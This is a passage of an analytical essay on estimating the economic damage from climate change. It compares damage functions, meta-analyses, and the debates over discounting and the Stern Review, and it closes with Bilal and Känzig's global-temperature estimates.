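At a 2% discount rate, GIVE produces an estimate of $185 and DICE-2023 produces $176. At 3%, the estimates are $80 and $87. Barrage and Nordhaus take this similarity as a sign that the discount rate explains most of the differences between recent estimates. But the similarity supports either damage function less than it seems to, because the two models count different things and use different growth forecasts.

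### Two ways to estimate damage

Economists get damage functions either by adding up separate kinds of damage or by using statistics on whole economies.

To add up damage, a researcher might estimate how much wheat a degree of warming would destroy, multiply it by the price of wheat, and repeat this for other kinds of harm. The result is easy to check, but it leaves out harms nobody has studied and the way one loss affects another, as when a drought raises food prices. Some economists therefore feed the separate losses into a model of linked markets, in which farmers can switch crops and countries can trade. These models usually omit harm to health and nature, which has no market price.

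Tol (2024) compared nine studies of this kind at 2.5°C of warming. The losses they published averaged 1.58% of income, but every study left out some effects of warming. When he filled each gap with the average from the studies that covered it, the total rose to 2.71%. The biggest items were "other markets" (0.64%), which is mostly the effect of heat on workers' productivity, and health (0.48%), while farming came to only 0.23%.

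Researchers can also use statistics on whole economies to estimate damage without listing each kind of harm. Some compare incomes in hot and cool places and use the difference to predict the effects of warming. Their figures include the ways people in hot places have already adapted, from building styles to working hours. But hot and cool countries also differ in their history, institutions and diseases, whose effects are hard to separate from those of climate. Panel studies avoid much of this problem by comparing each country with itself in hotter and cooler years.

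### What the studies say when combined

There are now enough estimates for economists to conduct meta-analyses, in which they collect every estimate that meets certain criteria and fit a curve through them.

Tol collected 69 estimates from 39 studies. The 13 estimates for 2.5°C of warming show an average loss of 1.7% of income. He then fitted several formulas to the full set, and the main ones give losses of 1.5% to 2.4% at 3°C. At 2.5°C, the uncertainty is much larger than the estimate, with a range from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 4%. He excluded panel studies of weather and growth, apart from one that reported only its implications for climate change.

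Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner get much higher figures. Their 2017 analysis, with 26 estimates from 20 studies, put the loss at 3°C at 7–8% of GDP, or 9–10% with the risk of catastrophe. Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, presented an update, first released in 2025, with 105 estimates from 38 studies. They included panel studies and let the loss depend on what each study had counted. Their formula for the percentage loss is

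0.622 × T^1.5 + 1.775 × T^1.5 (if the study includes catastrophes) + 1.997 × T (if it includes effects on growth).

| Estimate | Loss at 3°C | Delay at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Tol, main formulas | 1.5–2.4% | about 1 year |
| DICE-2023 | 3.1% | 1.6 years |
| Howard and Sterner, first term only | 3.2% | 1.6 years |
| Howard and Sterner, with growth effects | 9.2% | 4.9 years |
| Howard and Sterner, with catastrophes | 12.5% | 6.7 years |
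| Howard and Sterner, with both | 18.5% | 10 years |
| Howard and Sterner, weighted estimate | 7.1–12.6% | 4–7 years |

The weighted estimate assumes a probability of about 60% that growth effects belong in the total, and about the same for tipping points. Both probabilities come from another study. The lower end counts only tipping points, and the upper end uses the broader category of catastrophes.

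The first term of Howard and Sterner's formula gives nearly the same loss as DICE-2023, although the DICE figure already includes 1% for tipping points. Most of the remaining gap comes from the other two terms, which are the least certain. The standard error of the catastrophe term is larger than the term itself, so the data are consistent with no extra loss or with a loss three times the estimate.

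The growth term has become weaker too. It relied partly on a 2024 study by Kotz and colleagues that *Nature* later retracted because of errors in its data. When Howard and Sterner replaced that study with others, the growth term fell by a third to a half and was no longer statistically significant. The loss with growth effects but without catastrophes fell from 9.2% to 6.3–7.4%. *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change*, an article by Howard and a colleague in The Regulatory Review, gives a central estimate of 7% at 3°C without the retracted study.

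The two camps also criticize how the other combines estimates. Tol writes that Howard and Sterner misread some papers and counted some estimates twice in their 2017 analysis. He also objects to mixing level effects and growth effects, because the size of a growth effect at 3°C depends on how many years the heat has lasted. Howard and Sterner had complained in 2017 that earlier reviews gave too much weight to a few authors who kept updating their own work. To test this, Tol treated six of Nordhaus's papers as one estimate and grouped other related papers in the same way. His central curve barely changed.

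The objection about growth effects is strong, but leaving out all panel studies removes, before the averaging starts, most of the studies that find large losses. In *Methodology Matters*, a summary of the same analysis, Howard (2025) attributes the gap with DICE mainly to such choices about which studies to include, how to weight them, and whether to adjust for their methods.

### Pindyck: the formulas are arbitrary

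Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that integrated assessment models are "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". His main complaint was that neither economic theory nor data determines the shape of damage functions, so modelers pick a convenient formula and choose numbers that give a reasonable-looking result. Much of the output is therefore the modeler's opinion, even though it looks like knowledge.

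Some of the modelers' own work supports him. Tol says economists proposed nearly all the formulas he tested because they were mathematically convenient. The formulas fit the data almost equally well, with the quadratic getting a weight of 17% for its fit and a straight line 14%. In DICE-2023, about half of the loss at 3°C comes from the survey of published estimates, a third from a single study of tipping points, and a sixth from the modelers' judgment.

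Barrage and Nordhaus defend simple models in general, though they do not answer Pindyck directly. They say that a model need not copy the world in detail, and that a small one can show clearly what people give up today for consumption later. They also publish results for a damage function that triples the loss at 3°C, to 9%. This raises the social cost of carbon from $66 to $124, a smaller increase than cutting the discount rate from 3% to 1% produces.

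This is a good reason to use DICE to see which assumptions matter, but it gives little support to any particular loss in 2100, because that loss depends almost entirely on the damage function. GIVE is less open to Pindyck's criticism, since its formulas for deaths and crops come from reviews of measured effects and include margins of error. When Rennert and colleagues replaced their four damage functions with two global ones from meta-analyses, their result changed by between −18% and +11%.

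Pindyck suggested asking experts directly how likely a very large loss is. This gives higher estimates but still relies on judgment. Two surveys by Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan, both in Tol's list, found average expected losses of 9.2% and 8.5% at 3°C of warming. Tol replies that it is unclear why experts should be so much more pessimistic than the studies. They may be allowing for harms nobody has measured, but we can't tell from the surveys whether they allow for the right amount.

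### Keen: roofs and geography

The Australian economist Steve Keen attacked the data behind the formulas in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2020). One of his targets was a 1991 calculation by Nordhaus, who had sorted the American economy by its exposure to climate. Nordhaus judged that about 87% of output would hardly be affected, including most manufacturing and services, where much of the work happens indoors. Keen replied that this confuses climate with weather. A roof keeps the rain off an office, but the people inside still need food, electricity and supplies from places that may be flooding or too hot to work in.

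The modelers can answer that damage estimates have changed since the early studies. Nordhaus's 1991 estimate was a loss of 1% of income at 3°C of warming, and the estimate in DICE-2023 is three times as large. The largest item in Tol's comparison of nine studies is the effect of heat on workers, which was mostly missing from the 1991 calculation. Some of the newer estimates may be too high, because they assume that nobody installs more air conditioning.

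But the part of that reply that best answers Keen, the figure for "other markets", rests on only two of the nine studies, with estimates of 0.30% and 0.99%. Tol gave the other seven the average of those two.

Tol also argues more broadly that people who think the models miss the worst damage must believe that the missing effects are mostly harmful, and that researchers have somehow overlooked the most important ones for more than 40 years. His own table partly undercuts this, since filling the gaps raised the total by 72%. But the total was still under 3%, which supports him on the size of the damage. Filling gaps this way can only add harms that at least one study has already priced.

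Keen's other main objection is that comparing places within today's climate can't show the effects of warming the whole planet. Florida is far hotter than Minnesota and not much poorer, which suggests that several degrees of warming would do little harm. But Florida can buy grain from cooler states. If the whole planet warms, every region changes at once, along with its rainfall, coastlines and trading partners.

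Tol accepts that these studies assume differences between places can stand in for changes over time. He values them because they record how people have actually adapted. He also points out that this adaptation has a limit because, unlike people in cooler cities, those in the hottest will have no warmer city to copy.

Keen is right that the method is unreliable, but it does not always give small losses. In Tol's list, one comparison between countries gives a loss of 3.8% at only 1°C, while a model in which people and businesses can move freely to cooler regions gives a gain of 5.1% at 4.6°C. Poor institutions in many hot countries can make heat look more harmful than it is, and trade with cooler regions can make it look less harmful.

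Comparing hotter and cooler years in the same country removes most of these differences between places, but Tol does not trust that method either, because the effect of one hot year may differ from the effect of lasting warming. A farmer who loses a crop in one hot summer may plant something else once every summer is hot, or may run out of irrigation water after ten hot summers.

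## The case that a century of warming costs a few years of growth

Economists who regard warming as a modest cost start from the published estimates of damage, most of which come to a few percent of income, or a year or two of growth. They also point out that war, disease and dirty air have cost the world far more, and that people reduced most of those costs while growing much richer.

### Tol's 14 estimates

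In *The Economic Effects of Climate Change*, Tol (2009) found only 14 estimates of the total damage from warming. He judged the loss roughly equal to one year of growth in the world economy, but not negligible, because people would bear it every year.

Most of the estimates describe what 2.5°C of warming would do to an economy like today's. In an earlier version of the review, *The Economic Impact of Climate Change* (2008), Tol gave the average loss from that much warming as 0.7% of GDP, with a standard deviation of 1.2%. He found it reassuring that researchers using different methods had reached similar answers. Some, including Nordhaus and Tol, added up separate kinds of damage. Others compared warm and cool places. Robert Mendelsohn compared prices and spending, while David Maddison compared what households buy and, with Katrin Rehdanz, how happy people say they are.

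Tol gave several reasons why the total is small. Extra carbon dioxide helps crops, and most of the world's output comes from the temperate zone, which benefits from milder winters. People also adapt, and studies that allow for this find smaller losses than earlier ones, which assumed farmers and firms would not. The curve he fitted to the estimates showed the world gaining from warming at first, with the largest gain at about 1.1°C.

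Tol acknowledged that the evidence was thin. Nearly all the researchers belonged to two groups, one at Yale and one at University College London. One of the 14 estimates, by Chris Hope, averaged earlier figures by Tol and Samuel Fankhauser, so it added no independent evidence. Only five of the 14 included any measure of uncertainty. Tol thought bad surprises were more likely than good ones, and he concluded that governments should err on the side of cutting emissions too much.

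The economist Julie Nelson complained in *A Review of Only Part of the Literature* (2009) that Tol had left out the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study. But Stern had adopted Hope's work, which was already on Tol's list.

### The missing minus signs

Tol's 2009 table showed two losses as gains. In *Correction and Update* (2014), he blamed "gremlins" for dropping the minus signs. The table had listed Erica Plambeck and Hope's estimate of a 2.5% loss as a 2.5% gain, and Hope's estimate of a 0.9% loss as a 0.9% gain. Only the second mistake also affected the graph and the fitted curve.

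That mistake mattered more than its size suggests. In 2008 Tol had cited Hope, Mendelsohn and his own 2002 study for the idea that moderate warming brings net benefits. But Hope had found a loss, and Mendelsohn's gains were close to zero, so the only large gain was Tol's own estimate of 2.3% at 1°C.

The correction also added newer studies, bringing the total to 21 estimates. *Richard Tol's 2014 Corrected and Updated Estimates of the Welfare Impact* (2014) reproduces the corrected table, which includes losses of 1.8% at 2.9°C, 11.5% at 3.2°C and 4.6% at 5.4°C. Bob Ward, who works on climate policy at the London School of Economics, noted that the updated analysis called the impacts "always negative". A draft chapter of the IPCC's 2014 report had repeated the claim that moderate warming may be beneficial. The IPCC dropped the claim from the final version after Ward complained, according to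 HuffPost's *Significant Errors in Study Suggesting Global Warming is Good for the World*.

The correction also had errors. A commentary from LSE (2014) pointed out that it still gave the wrong temperature for one of Nordhaus's estimates, and Retraction Watch's *Second correx for controversial paper on the financial benefits of climate change* reported a second correction after readers found more problems. Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, found many errors in Tol's figures and could not reproduce some of them. From their own corrected list, they still estimated a loss of about 2% of income at 3°C and 8% at 6°C.

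So the errors badly weakened the claim that moderate warming is good for the world, but did little to weaken the claim that its cost is small. In Tol's later collection, the average loss at 2.5°C is 1.7%, which is more than double his 2008 figure but still slightly less than one year of growth.

### Lomborg's scorecard

The most direct comparison with twentieth-century problems is *How Much Have Global Problems Cost the World?* (2013), edited by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg. His think tank, the Copenhagen Consensus Center, asked economists to estimate the cost of ten problems from 1900 to 2050, each as a percentage of GDP at the time.

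These percentages include a value for lives cut short, so they do not measure missing output. In the *Introduction*, Lomborg puts the cost of air pollution in 1900 at 23% of world GDP. GDP would not have been 23% higher without the pollution, because most of that cost is the value placed on the lives lost. Air pollution killed about 0.18% of the world's people that year, so the 23% works out at nearly 130 years of average income for each death, including the smaller costs of sickness and damage. In the climate chapter, Tol values a death at 200 years of income. At that value, a cause that kills one person in a thousand each year costs 20% of GDP, even if it does not reduce production.

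On this measure, many ordinary problems look much worse than warming. Lomborg's summary for Project Syndicate says the cost of poor health fell from 32% of world GDP in 1900 to about 11% in 2013, and the cost of keeping women out of paid work fell from 17% to 7%. The cost of malnutrition fell from 11% to 6%, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *Is humanity in a better shape today*. Lomborg warns against adding such figures because the problems overlap. Better schooling, for instance, also reduced hunger.

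### War and warming in the same units

The economists Brock Blomberg and Gregory Hess wrote the chapter on war. In the working paper it is based on, *Armed Conflicts* (2011), they treat the cost of war as military spending, which uses up resources that people could otherwise have consumed. They assume that war does not change total output.

For the climate chapter, Tol ran his model FUND with the 20th century's actual temperatures, populations and incomes to calculate the economic effect of the change in climate (*The Economic Impact of Climate Change in the 20th Century*, 2011). The table combines his results with Blomberg and Hess's figures for war from *A Scorecard for Humanity*, all as a percentage of world GDP.

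| Period | Armed conflict | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | cost of about 20% | gain of about 0.5% |
| Second World War | cost of almost 40% | gain of about 0.5% |
| Korean War | cost of 7% | gain of about 0.5% |
| 2000–2013 | cost of about 1.7% | gain of about 1.4% |
| 2050 | cost of 1.6–1.8% | gain of 1.2% |
| 2100 | no estimate | loss of 1.2% |

Blomberg and Hess also asked how much consumption people in 2007 would give up to avoid going back to the military spending of 1944. If g is military spending as a share of military spending and private consumption combined, the answer is

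1 − [(1 − g₁₉₄₄) / (1 − g₂₀₀₇)] × (g₁₉₄₄ / g₂₀₀₇)^(g₂₀₀₇ / (1 − g₂₀₀₇)).

The first ratio is the fall in private consumption. The second term offsets a little of that loss, on the assumption that people place some value on defense. Weighted by the size of each economy, g was 33% in 1944 and 2.7% in 2007. People would therefore give up about 26% of their consumption every year to avoid returning to 1944, and 3.6% to avoid returning to 1952, during the Korean War. Even the 1952 figure is three times Tol's loss from warming in 2100.

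These figures probably understate the cost of war by a wide margin, because they leave out the collapses in output that Barro and Ursúa measured. *The Global Economic Burden of Violent Conflict* counts lost output and finds that world GDP in 2007 would have been 15.7% larger without any violent conflict since 1960. A later version of the research, reported in The Nation (Thailand)'s *Wars reduce the global economy by 12%, but certain nations benefit economically* (2023), puts the difference at 12% in 2014 if there had been no conflict since 1970. Like most climate estimates, both figures measure a gap against a baseline, and both are more than twice the 4.4% loss that DICE-2023 projects for 2100.

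The two chapters also value deaths differently. Blomberg and Hess assume that the risk of being killed makes people care less about the future, which raises their estimate from 26% to 39%. They count only the 25 million deaths in battle. At Tol's value of 200 years of income per death, the 60 to 80 million deaths of the Second World War would have cost roughly 100% of world GDP for each year of the war. Valuing deaths the same way in both chapters would therefore strengthen Lomborg's case.

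### Where the climate figures are weak

The figures for warming rest on much weaker evidence than those for war, for which governments kept records of military spending. Nobody measured the gains from warming. Tol calculated them with a single model and described the results as hypotheses for others to test.

Most of the gain comes from extra carbon dioxide rather than warming. Farming accounts for 0.8 points of the 1.4% gain in 2000, which combines a gain of about 1.1% of GDP from the carbon dioxide with a 0.3% loss from the changed climate. All effects other than the carbon dioxide benefit, including that loss, add up to a gain of only 0.3%. In FUND, farming benefits in every country and period, whereas studies of actual harvests found both gains and losses.

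In FUND, climate change also produced a health gain worth 0.4% of GDP in 2000, even though it caused 90,000 deaths that year. The value of a life in the model is proportional to local income, so preventing one death from cold in a rich country can outweigh several deaths in poor ones. The model's results for single countries can be bizarre, with the worst-affected country losing the equivalent of about 120% of its GDP around 1940, mainly through damage to health.

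Other models differ on whether twentieth-century warming brought a gain. Skeptical Science describes a comparison in which FUND and the 1999 version of DICE show a gain from human-caused warming, while the 2007 version of DICE and the 2002 version of PAGE show a loss. DICE-2023 implies that warming already costs 0.4% of output a year, whereas Tol projected a gain of 1.5% for 2025.

Ending the scorecard in 2050 also makes climate change look less costly. Tol projects that the gain from warming peaks around 2025, and in *A Scorecard for Humanity* he expects warming to become a net cost after 2070. By 2100, the extra energy for cooling alone would cost about 2% of GDP. Lomborg does report the loss for 2100 and says the later costs justify cost-effective action now.

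Tol had already explained in 2008 why the early gains should not affect policy. The climate responds slowly, so people will receive those gains whether or not they cut emissions. Policy can only influence the later decline, from a gain of 1.5% in 2025 to a loss of 1.2% in 2100. That decline of 2.7 percentage points equals less than a year and a half of growth, so the cost in FUND is small even without the early gains.

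A harder problem is that the scorecard compares the worst events of the past with an ordinary forecast of the future. Nobody in 1900 would have predicted that war would take almost 40% of world output in the 1940s. The war chapter's own three scenarios for 2050 all extend recent military spending, and none includes another world war. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that climate estimates, too, typically assume no tipping points before 2100, although climate scientists had warned that Arctic sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet could reach theirs this century.

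Comparing averages with averages is fairer. Military spending took about 5% of world GDP a year over the twentieth century, well above FUND's loss for 2100 but close to the 4.4% loss in DICE-2023. Blomberg and Hess also cite Barro's estimate that people would give up around 20% of GDP every year to be rid of rare economic disasters. That figure allows for disasters that may never happen, and it is still several times larger than most central estimates for warming.

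### A Great Depression in 2200

The comparison mentioned earlier between extreme warming in 2200 and the Great Depression comes from *Cleaning Up Our Mess*, an article for the Cato Institute by the economist David Levine (2022). He compared a 16.5% loss at 8.6°C, taken from Nordhaus's damage curve, with the 15% fall in world income during the Depression.

Levine does not give the formula behind the curve, but his number matches the one in the 2013 version of DICE:

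Loss = 0.00267T² / (1 + 0.00267T²).

He acknowledges that careful damage studies stop at about 6°C, so the figure for 8.6°C is an extrapolation. At the same temperature, the DICE-2023 formula gives a 26% loss of output, and Howard and Sterner's formula gives 60% if it includes catastrophes. The economist Martin Weitzman thought that 12°C might destroy 99% of output, whereas Nordhaus's curve gives a loss of around 30%.

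Levine also compares climate losses measured against a baseline with the Depression's fall from peak to trough. Measured against a baseline growing at 2% a year, the Depression's 15% fall becomes a gap of about 20%.

Levine's main point is that people in 2200 will be far richer than people today. At the pace of 1960–2020, world income per person would grow almost 27-fold by then, but he assumes it grows only 16-fold. If warming cut that income by 16.5%, people would still have more than 13 times today's income, and even after a 60% cut they would have more than six times as much. They would be poorer than people today only if warming cut their income by more than 94%.

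As with war and warming, the discount rate determines whether this distant loss or a depression today counts as worse. Levine considers a simplified case in which warming costs nothing for 200 years and then 16.5% of GDP every year forever. Under Stern's approach, which counts future generations almost equally, avoiding this would be worth giving up 13.2% of GDP every year, starting now. With well-being discounted at 2% a year, it would be worth only about 0.3%. A depression today that pushed GDP 20% below trend in three years, followed by a seven-year recovery, would be as bad as a permanent loss of about 0.1% of GDP under Stern's approach and about 2% at the higher rate.

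Levine's argument also depends on continued growth. He argues that if warming stopped growth altogether, emissions would also fall, limiting the loss to about 2%. That might hold if growth stopped early. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so an economy that burned coal for a hundred years and then stalled would still face most of the warming. His 2% also leaves out the lost growth itself. If income would have grown 16-fold by 2200 without warming, but instead stays at today's level, warming has cost 94% of income in 2200.

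## The case that warming is as costly as a great war or depression

In 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern warned the British government that unchecked warming could disrupt the world economy on the scale of the world wars and the Great Depression. In his calculations, warming does little damage before 2100, and the total is large mainly because he gives so much weight to later centuries. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig have since made a similar comparison, but they estimate that warming could halve output within this century.

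### Where the Stern Review's 5% to 20% came from

The Stern Review estimated that inaction would cost "at least 5% of global GDP each year, now and forever", or 20% or more with a wider range of risks. Stern also warned of disruption "on a scale similar to those associated with the great wars" and the Depression, and said it would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Dialogue Earth's *A Stern warning on global warming* quotes the passage.

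The percentages express losses as equivalent permanent cuts in consumption. Stern's team ran Chris Hope's PAGE model many times, with each run ending in 2200, and assumed that the percentage loss in that year would continue forever. The table shows the results for two climate scenarios. In the "high" scenario, warming also releases natural methane and reduces the amount of carbon dioxide that plants and soils absorb.

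| What the runs count | Baseline climate | High climate |
|---|---|---|
| Market losses | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Market losses and the risk of catastrophe | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| All of these, plus health and the environment | 10.9% | 14.4% |

The headline 5% estimate leaves out health and the environment. Stern's team reached 20% by starting from the 14.4% and adding an allowance for poor countries suffering most of the damage.

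Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, pointed out that the yearly losses behind the 14.4% average less than 1% of world output in 2050 and only 2.9% in 2100, before reaching 13.8% in 2200. Even in Stern's worst case, the average loss in 2100 is smaller than the 4.4% that DICE-2023 now projects under current policies.

These losses add up to 14.4% because Stern's team discounted future well-being by only 0.1% a year. At that rate, more than 80% of the total weight falls on the years after 2200, when the model ends. The weighted average of the yearly losses is about 12%, and most of the gap between that and 14.4% probably comes from the worst runs, which count disproportionately. At a discount rate of 3% a year, as in the version of DICE that Nordhaus was using, the same average losses would equal a permanent cut of only about 1%.

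The Review made the comparison with the wars separately from these runs. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) lists it among the Review's "qualitative images", apart from the estimates. The average loss does not come close to the Depression's 15% fall in world output until around 2200, and it is a shortfall from a much higher baseline. Stern did write of "risks", though, and in the worst 5% of the high-climate runs the loss in 2200 is more than 35%, which would be on the scale of a world war, but two centuries from now.

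The comparison also fails when past disasters are discounted in the same way. Under Stern's approach, a depression followed by full recovery is as bad as a permanent cut of about 0.1%, so even his lowest headline figure is some 50 times worse. At Nordhaus's 3% discount rate on well-being, the depression is worse than Stern's average path of losses from warming. The two are about equal, each equivalent to a permanent cut of roughly 2%, only if that rate is close to 2%.

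### Stern and Nordhaus on discounting

Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to care less about them. He discounted future well-being only because humanity might die out first. He set this discount at 0.1% a year, which implies about a 10% chance of extinction per century. Consumption per person grows by 1.3% a year in his projection, and he set η at 1, so the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate for money of 1.4% a year.

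Nordhaus instead chose a rate that matches what investments actually earn, which was about 5.5% in the version of DICE he published soon afterward. Damage of $100 in 100 years is worth $25 today at Stern's rate of 1.4%, and 47 cents at Nordhaus's 5.5%. Stern would therefore spend about 50 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent it.

Nordhaus accepted that warming is harmful and that governments should put a price on carbon. He called the Review's results "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size". But he objected that near-zero discounting leads to conclusions that hardly anyone would accept. By his calculation, Stern's assumptions would justify paying $7 trillion today, or about 15% of a year's world consumption, to prevent a hypothetical quirk of the climate that would cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 on. He added that a country that reasoned this way about defense might start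 a war now over a shift in the balance of power two centuries away.

Nordhaus also pointed out that Stern was asking people to give up consumption for the sake of descendants more than ten times as rich. In the Review's projection, average consumption grows from $7,600 a year in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200. A 13.8% loss would reduce the 2200 figure to $81,000.

Nordhaus then tested how much the discount rate mattered by putting Stern's 0.1% into DICE, which raised the best carbon price for 2005 from about $5 to $43 per ton of carbon dioxide (converted from his prices per ton of carbon). The Review's figure was about $85, so discounting explained much of the gap but not all of it. He then kept the 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, which brought the model's return on investment back in line with actual returns, and the carbon price fell back to about $5.

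Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007), a group that included Stern, defended the Review against other critics who had made similar points. They agreed that reasonable people can differ about ethics, "but that does not mean any old assumption will do". Market returns probably cannot settle the question either, because they mostly reflect how living people plan for their own lifetimes, and people who will be born in 2150 cannot take part in today's markets.

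Nordhaus's last run is harder to answer, since it treats all generations almost equally and still gives a low carbon price. It differs from Stern's approach by reducing the value of an extra dollar more sharply as the recipient gets richer. But anyone who accepts an η of 2.25 should also give much more weight to losses in poor countries, where warming does the most harm. Nordhaus's run leaves out this extra weight because DICE treats the world as a single economy.

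### Why Bilal and Känzig use the temperature of the whole planet

Bilal and Känzig's case does not depend on the far future. It depends on a new way of measuring what heat does to output.

In panel studies, researchers usually subtract whatever happened to all countries in the same year, to avoid confusing the effects of weather with those of a world financial crisis. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2026), Bilal and Känzig argue that this also removes any harm that a warmer planet does everywhere at once. They therefore study how output responds to the planet's average temperature, including the oceans.

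They use two data sets. The longer one extends Barro and Ursúa's figures to cover 43 countries from 1860 to 2019. The broader one comes from the Penn World Tables, a standard collection of national economic statistics, and covers 173 countries from 1960 to 2019.

Output and temperature have both risen for more than a century, so a simple comparison would show little except that they rose together. Bilal and Känzig look instead at years that were unexpectedly warm or cool. For the data from 1960 on, they define a temperature shock as

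shock in year t = T(t) − [a + b₁T(t−2) + b₂T(t−3) + b₃T(t−4)],

where T is the planet's average temperature and a standard regression supplies a and the three b's. The expression in brackets is the best forecast from temperatures at least two years old, so the shock is whatever that forecast missed. Most shocks are 0.1–0.2°C, and the largest are about 0.3°C. They come from natural causes such as volcanic eruptions, small changes in the sun's output, and El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that happens every two to seven years.

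Bilal and Känzig then estimate how much output per person had changed by the end of the shock year and each of the next ten years. They run a separate regression for each horizon, adjusting for recent growth, recessions, commodity prices and interest rates. After a 1°C shock, output falls by only 2–3% at first, but the loss grows for five or six years.

| | 173 countries, 1960–2019 | 43 countries, 1860–2019 |
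|---|---|---|
| Largest fall after a 1°C shock | 14% | 18% |
| 95% confidence interval | 6–22% | 6–30% |
| Years until the largest fall | 6 | 5 |
| Loss from a permanent 1°C | 22% | 34% |

No temperature shock in the data was close to 1°C. In the broader data set, a more typical shock of 0.15°C is associated with a fall of about 2% in world output per person, slightly less than the drop in 2009.

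The last row of the table is larger because it estimates the effect of a permanent 1°C rise, whereas the shocks fade. A year after a 1°C shock, much of the extra warmth has gone, and for most of the following decade the planet is only about 0.5°C warmer than it would have been. To adjust for this, Bilal and Känzig divide the total lost output over the whole period by the total extra warmth. If, say, the yearly losses added up to 110% of a year's output and the extra warmth to five degree-years, a permanent 1°C rise would lower output by 22%. This method is standard but only approximate here, because neither the warmth nor the loss has fully disappeared by the tenth year.

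When they repeat the exercise with each country's own temperature, a 1°C shock lowers output by about 1% and a permanent 1°C rise lowers it by 3%. That is in line with earlier panel studies and not statistically different from zero. So the large result comes from the choice of temperature, not from the statistical method or the list of countries. If they are right, this matters beyond academic economics, because central banks and financial firms mostly test their exposure to climate change with estimates from local temperatures, as Schneider notes in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*.

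### Oceans and extreme weather

A degree of warming across the whole planet would do about seven times as much harm to a country as a degree of warming within its borders, because global warming also brings more storms and heavy rain. These depend on how warm the oceans are and how much moisture the air holds, which a country's own temperature does little to change. Bilal said in the Harvard Gazette that when Germany alone is slightly hotter, it tends to have more heat waves but no more wind or rain than usual, whereas a hotter planet brings more of all three.

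Bilal and Känzig used daily weather records to count how often each country had days that were extreme by 1950–1980 standards, then estimated how those counts changed after a global temperature shock. They also estimated how much each kind of extreme weather lowers output.

| Kind of weather | Increase after a 1°C global shock | Largest fall in output from that increase |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat | about fivefold | 2% |
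| Drought | 15% | 1.5% |
| Extreme rain or snow | more than 50% | 0.5% |
| Extreme wind | nearly 40% | 0.4% |

After a local shock, heat and drought increase much less, and rain and wind hardly change.

Adding these losses to the effect of local temperature, and allowing for the extra extremes in later years, gives a peak fall of just over 6%, which accounts for a little over half of the loss they attribute to global temperature. Damage spreading through trade explains little of the rest. They find that ocean temperature matters more than land temperature, though they caution that this comparison is noisy.

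This is good evidence that the planet's temperature carries information that a country's own temperature does not. But nearly half of the loss still has no known cause. Bilal and Känzig suggest that the unexplained part comes from harms they did not measure. It could also mean that the original estimate is too high.

The losses are unusually widespread. They peak at close to 20% in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and around 10% in Europe and North America, though the regional figures are imprecise. By contrast, many studies of local temperature find that cold, rich countries lose little from heat or even gain from it.

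### A loss of half of output by 2100

To turn these estimates into a forecast, Bilal and Känzig use a growth model with much the same structure as DICE. Warming lowers productivity, and people respond by changing how much they save and invest. In simplified form, productivity in year t is

A(t) = A₀ × exp[−(z₀T(t) + z₁T(t−1) + z₂T(t−2) + …)],

where T is now warming since 2024, A₀ is productivity without that warming, and the z's measure how much damage remains after each number of years. Bilal and Känzig choose the z's so that the model reproduces the fall in output in their data. A single year that is 1°C warmer lowers productivity by up to 4%, with the worst of it two years later, and the effect then takes about a decade to fade.

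They assume that each year's damage eventually disappears, so warming lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. The losses are still huge, because permanent warming adds new damage every year before the old damage has faded.

In their main scenario, the world warms steadily from 2024 and reaches 3°C above pre-industrial levels in 2100. By then, productivity is 40% below baseline. Lower productivity makes investment less profitable, so the economy has 51% less capital. Output is therefore 0.60 × 0.49^0.33, or about 0.47 of its baseline level, a loss of 53%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 77%. Output is already 28% below baseline in 2050.

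The same model gives a social cost of carbon of $1,207 per ton, with a confidence interval of $399 to $2,015. When it uses estimates based on local temperature, the long-run output loss is 9% and the social cost of carbon is $149 per ton, close to the figures from DICE and GIVE.

Discounting matters much less here than in the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. If Bilal and Känzig discount future well-being at 4% a year instead of 2%, the loss from warming falls from the equivalent of a permanent 35% cut in consumption to a little over 20%. The amount of warming matters more. The loss is above 50% if the planet reaches 5°C in 2100, and below 15% only if warming stays near 1.5°C.

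### How 12% became more than 20%

The 2024 versions of the paper made headlines with the estimate that 1°C of warming would cut world GDP by 12% (Milman, 2024, *Economic damage from climate change six times worse than thought*, the Guardian). The published paper gives a loss of more than 20%, which makes the damage appear to have nearly doubled in two years.

Most of that increase comes from a change in what the number measures. In the August 2024 version of Bilal and Känzig's paper, 12% was the largest fall in output after a 1°C shock that partly fades. The later figure is for a permanent 1°C rise. The estimate for a shock that partly fades has hardly changed. In 2026, it was about 12% when they used total world output from 1960 on, and 14% when they averaged across countries.

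| Version | Fall after a 1°C shock | Permanent-consumption equivalent | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 12% | 31% | $1,056 |
| August 2024 | 12% | 29% | $1,065 |
| November 2024 | 12% | 25% | $1,367 |
| 2026 | 12–14% | 35% | $1,207 |

The other figures have risen and fallen as Bilal and Känzig revised their model. In the August 2024 version, the loss in 2100 was 47%. They assumed then that warming made machines and buildings wear out faster, an effect they later dropped, and that the climate responds relatively weakly to carbon dioxide. With the middle estimate of that response, which they now use, the August version would have given a social cost of carbon of more than $1,700, so on this basis their figure has fallen by more than a quarter.

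### What "a permanent Great Depression" means

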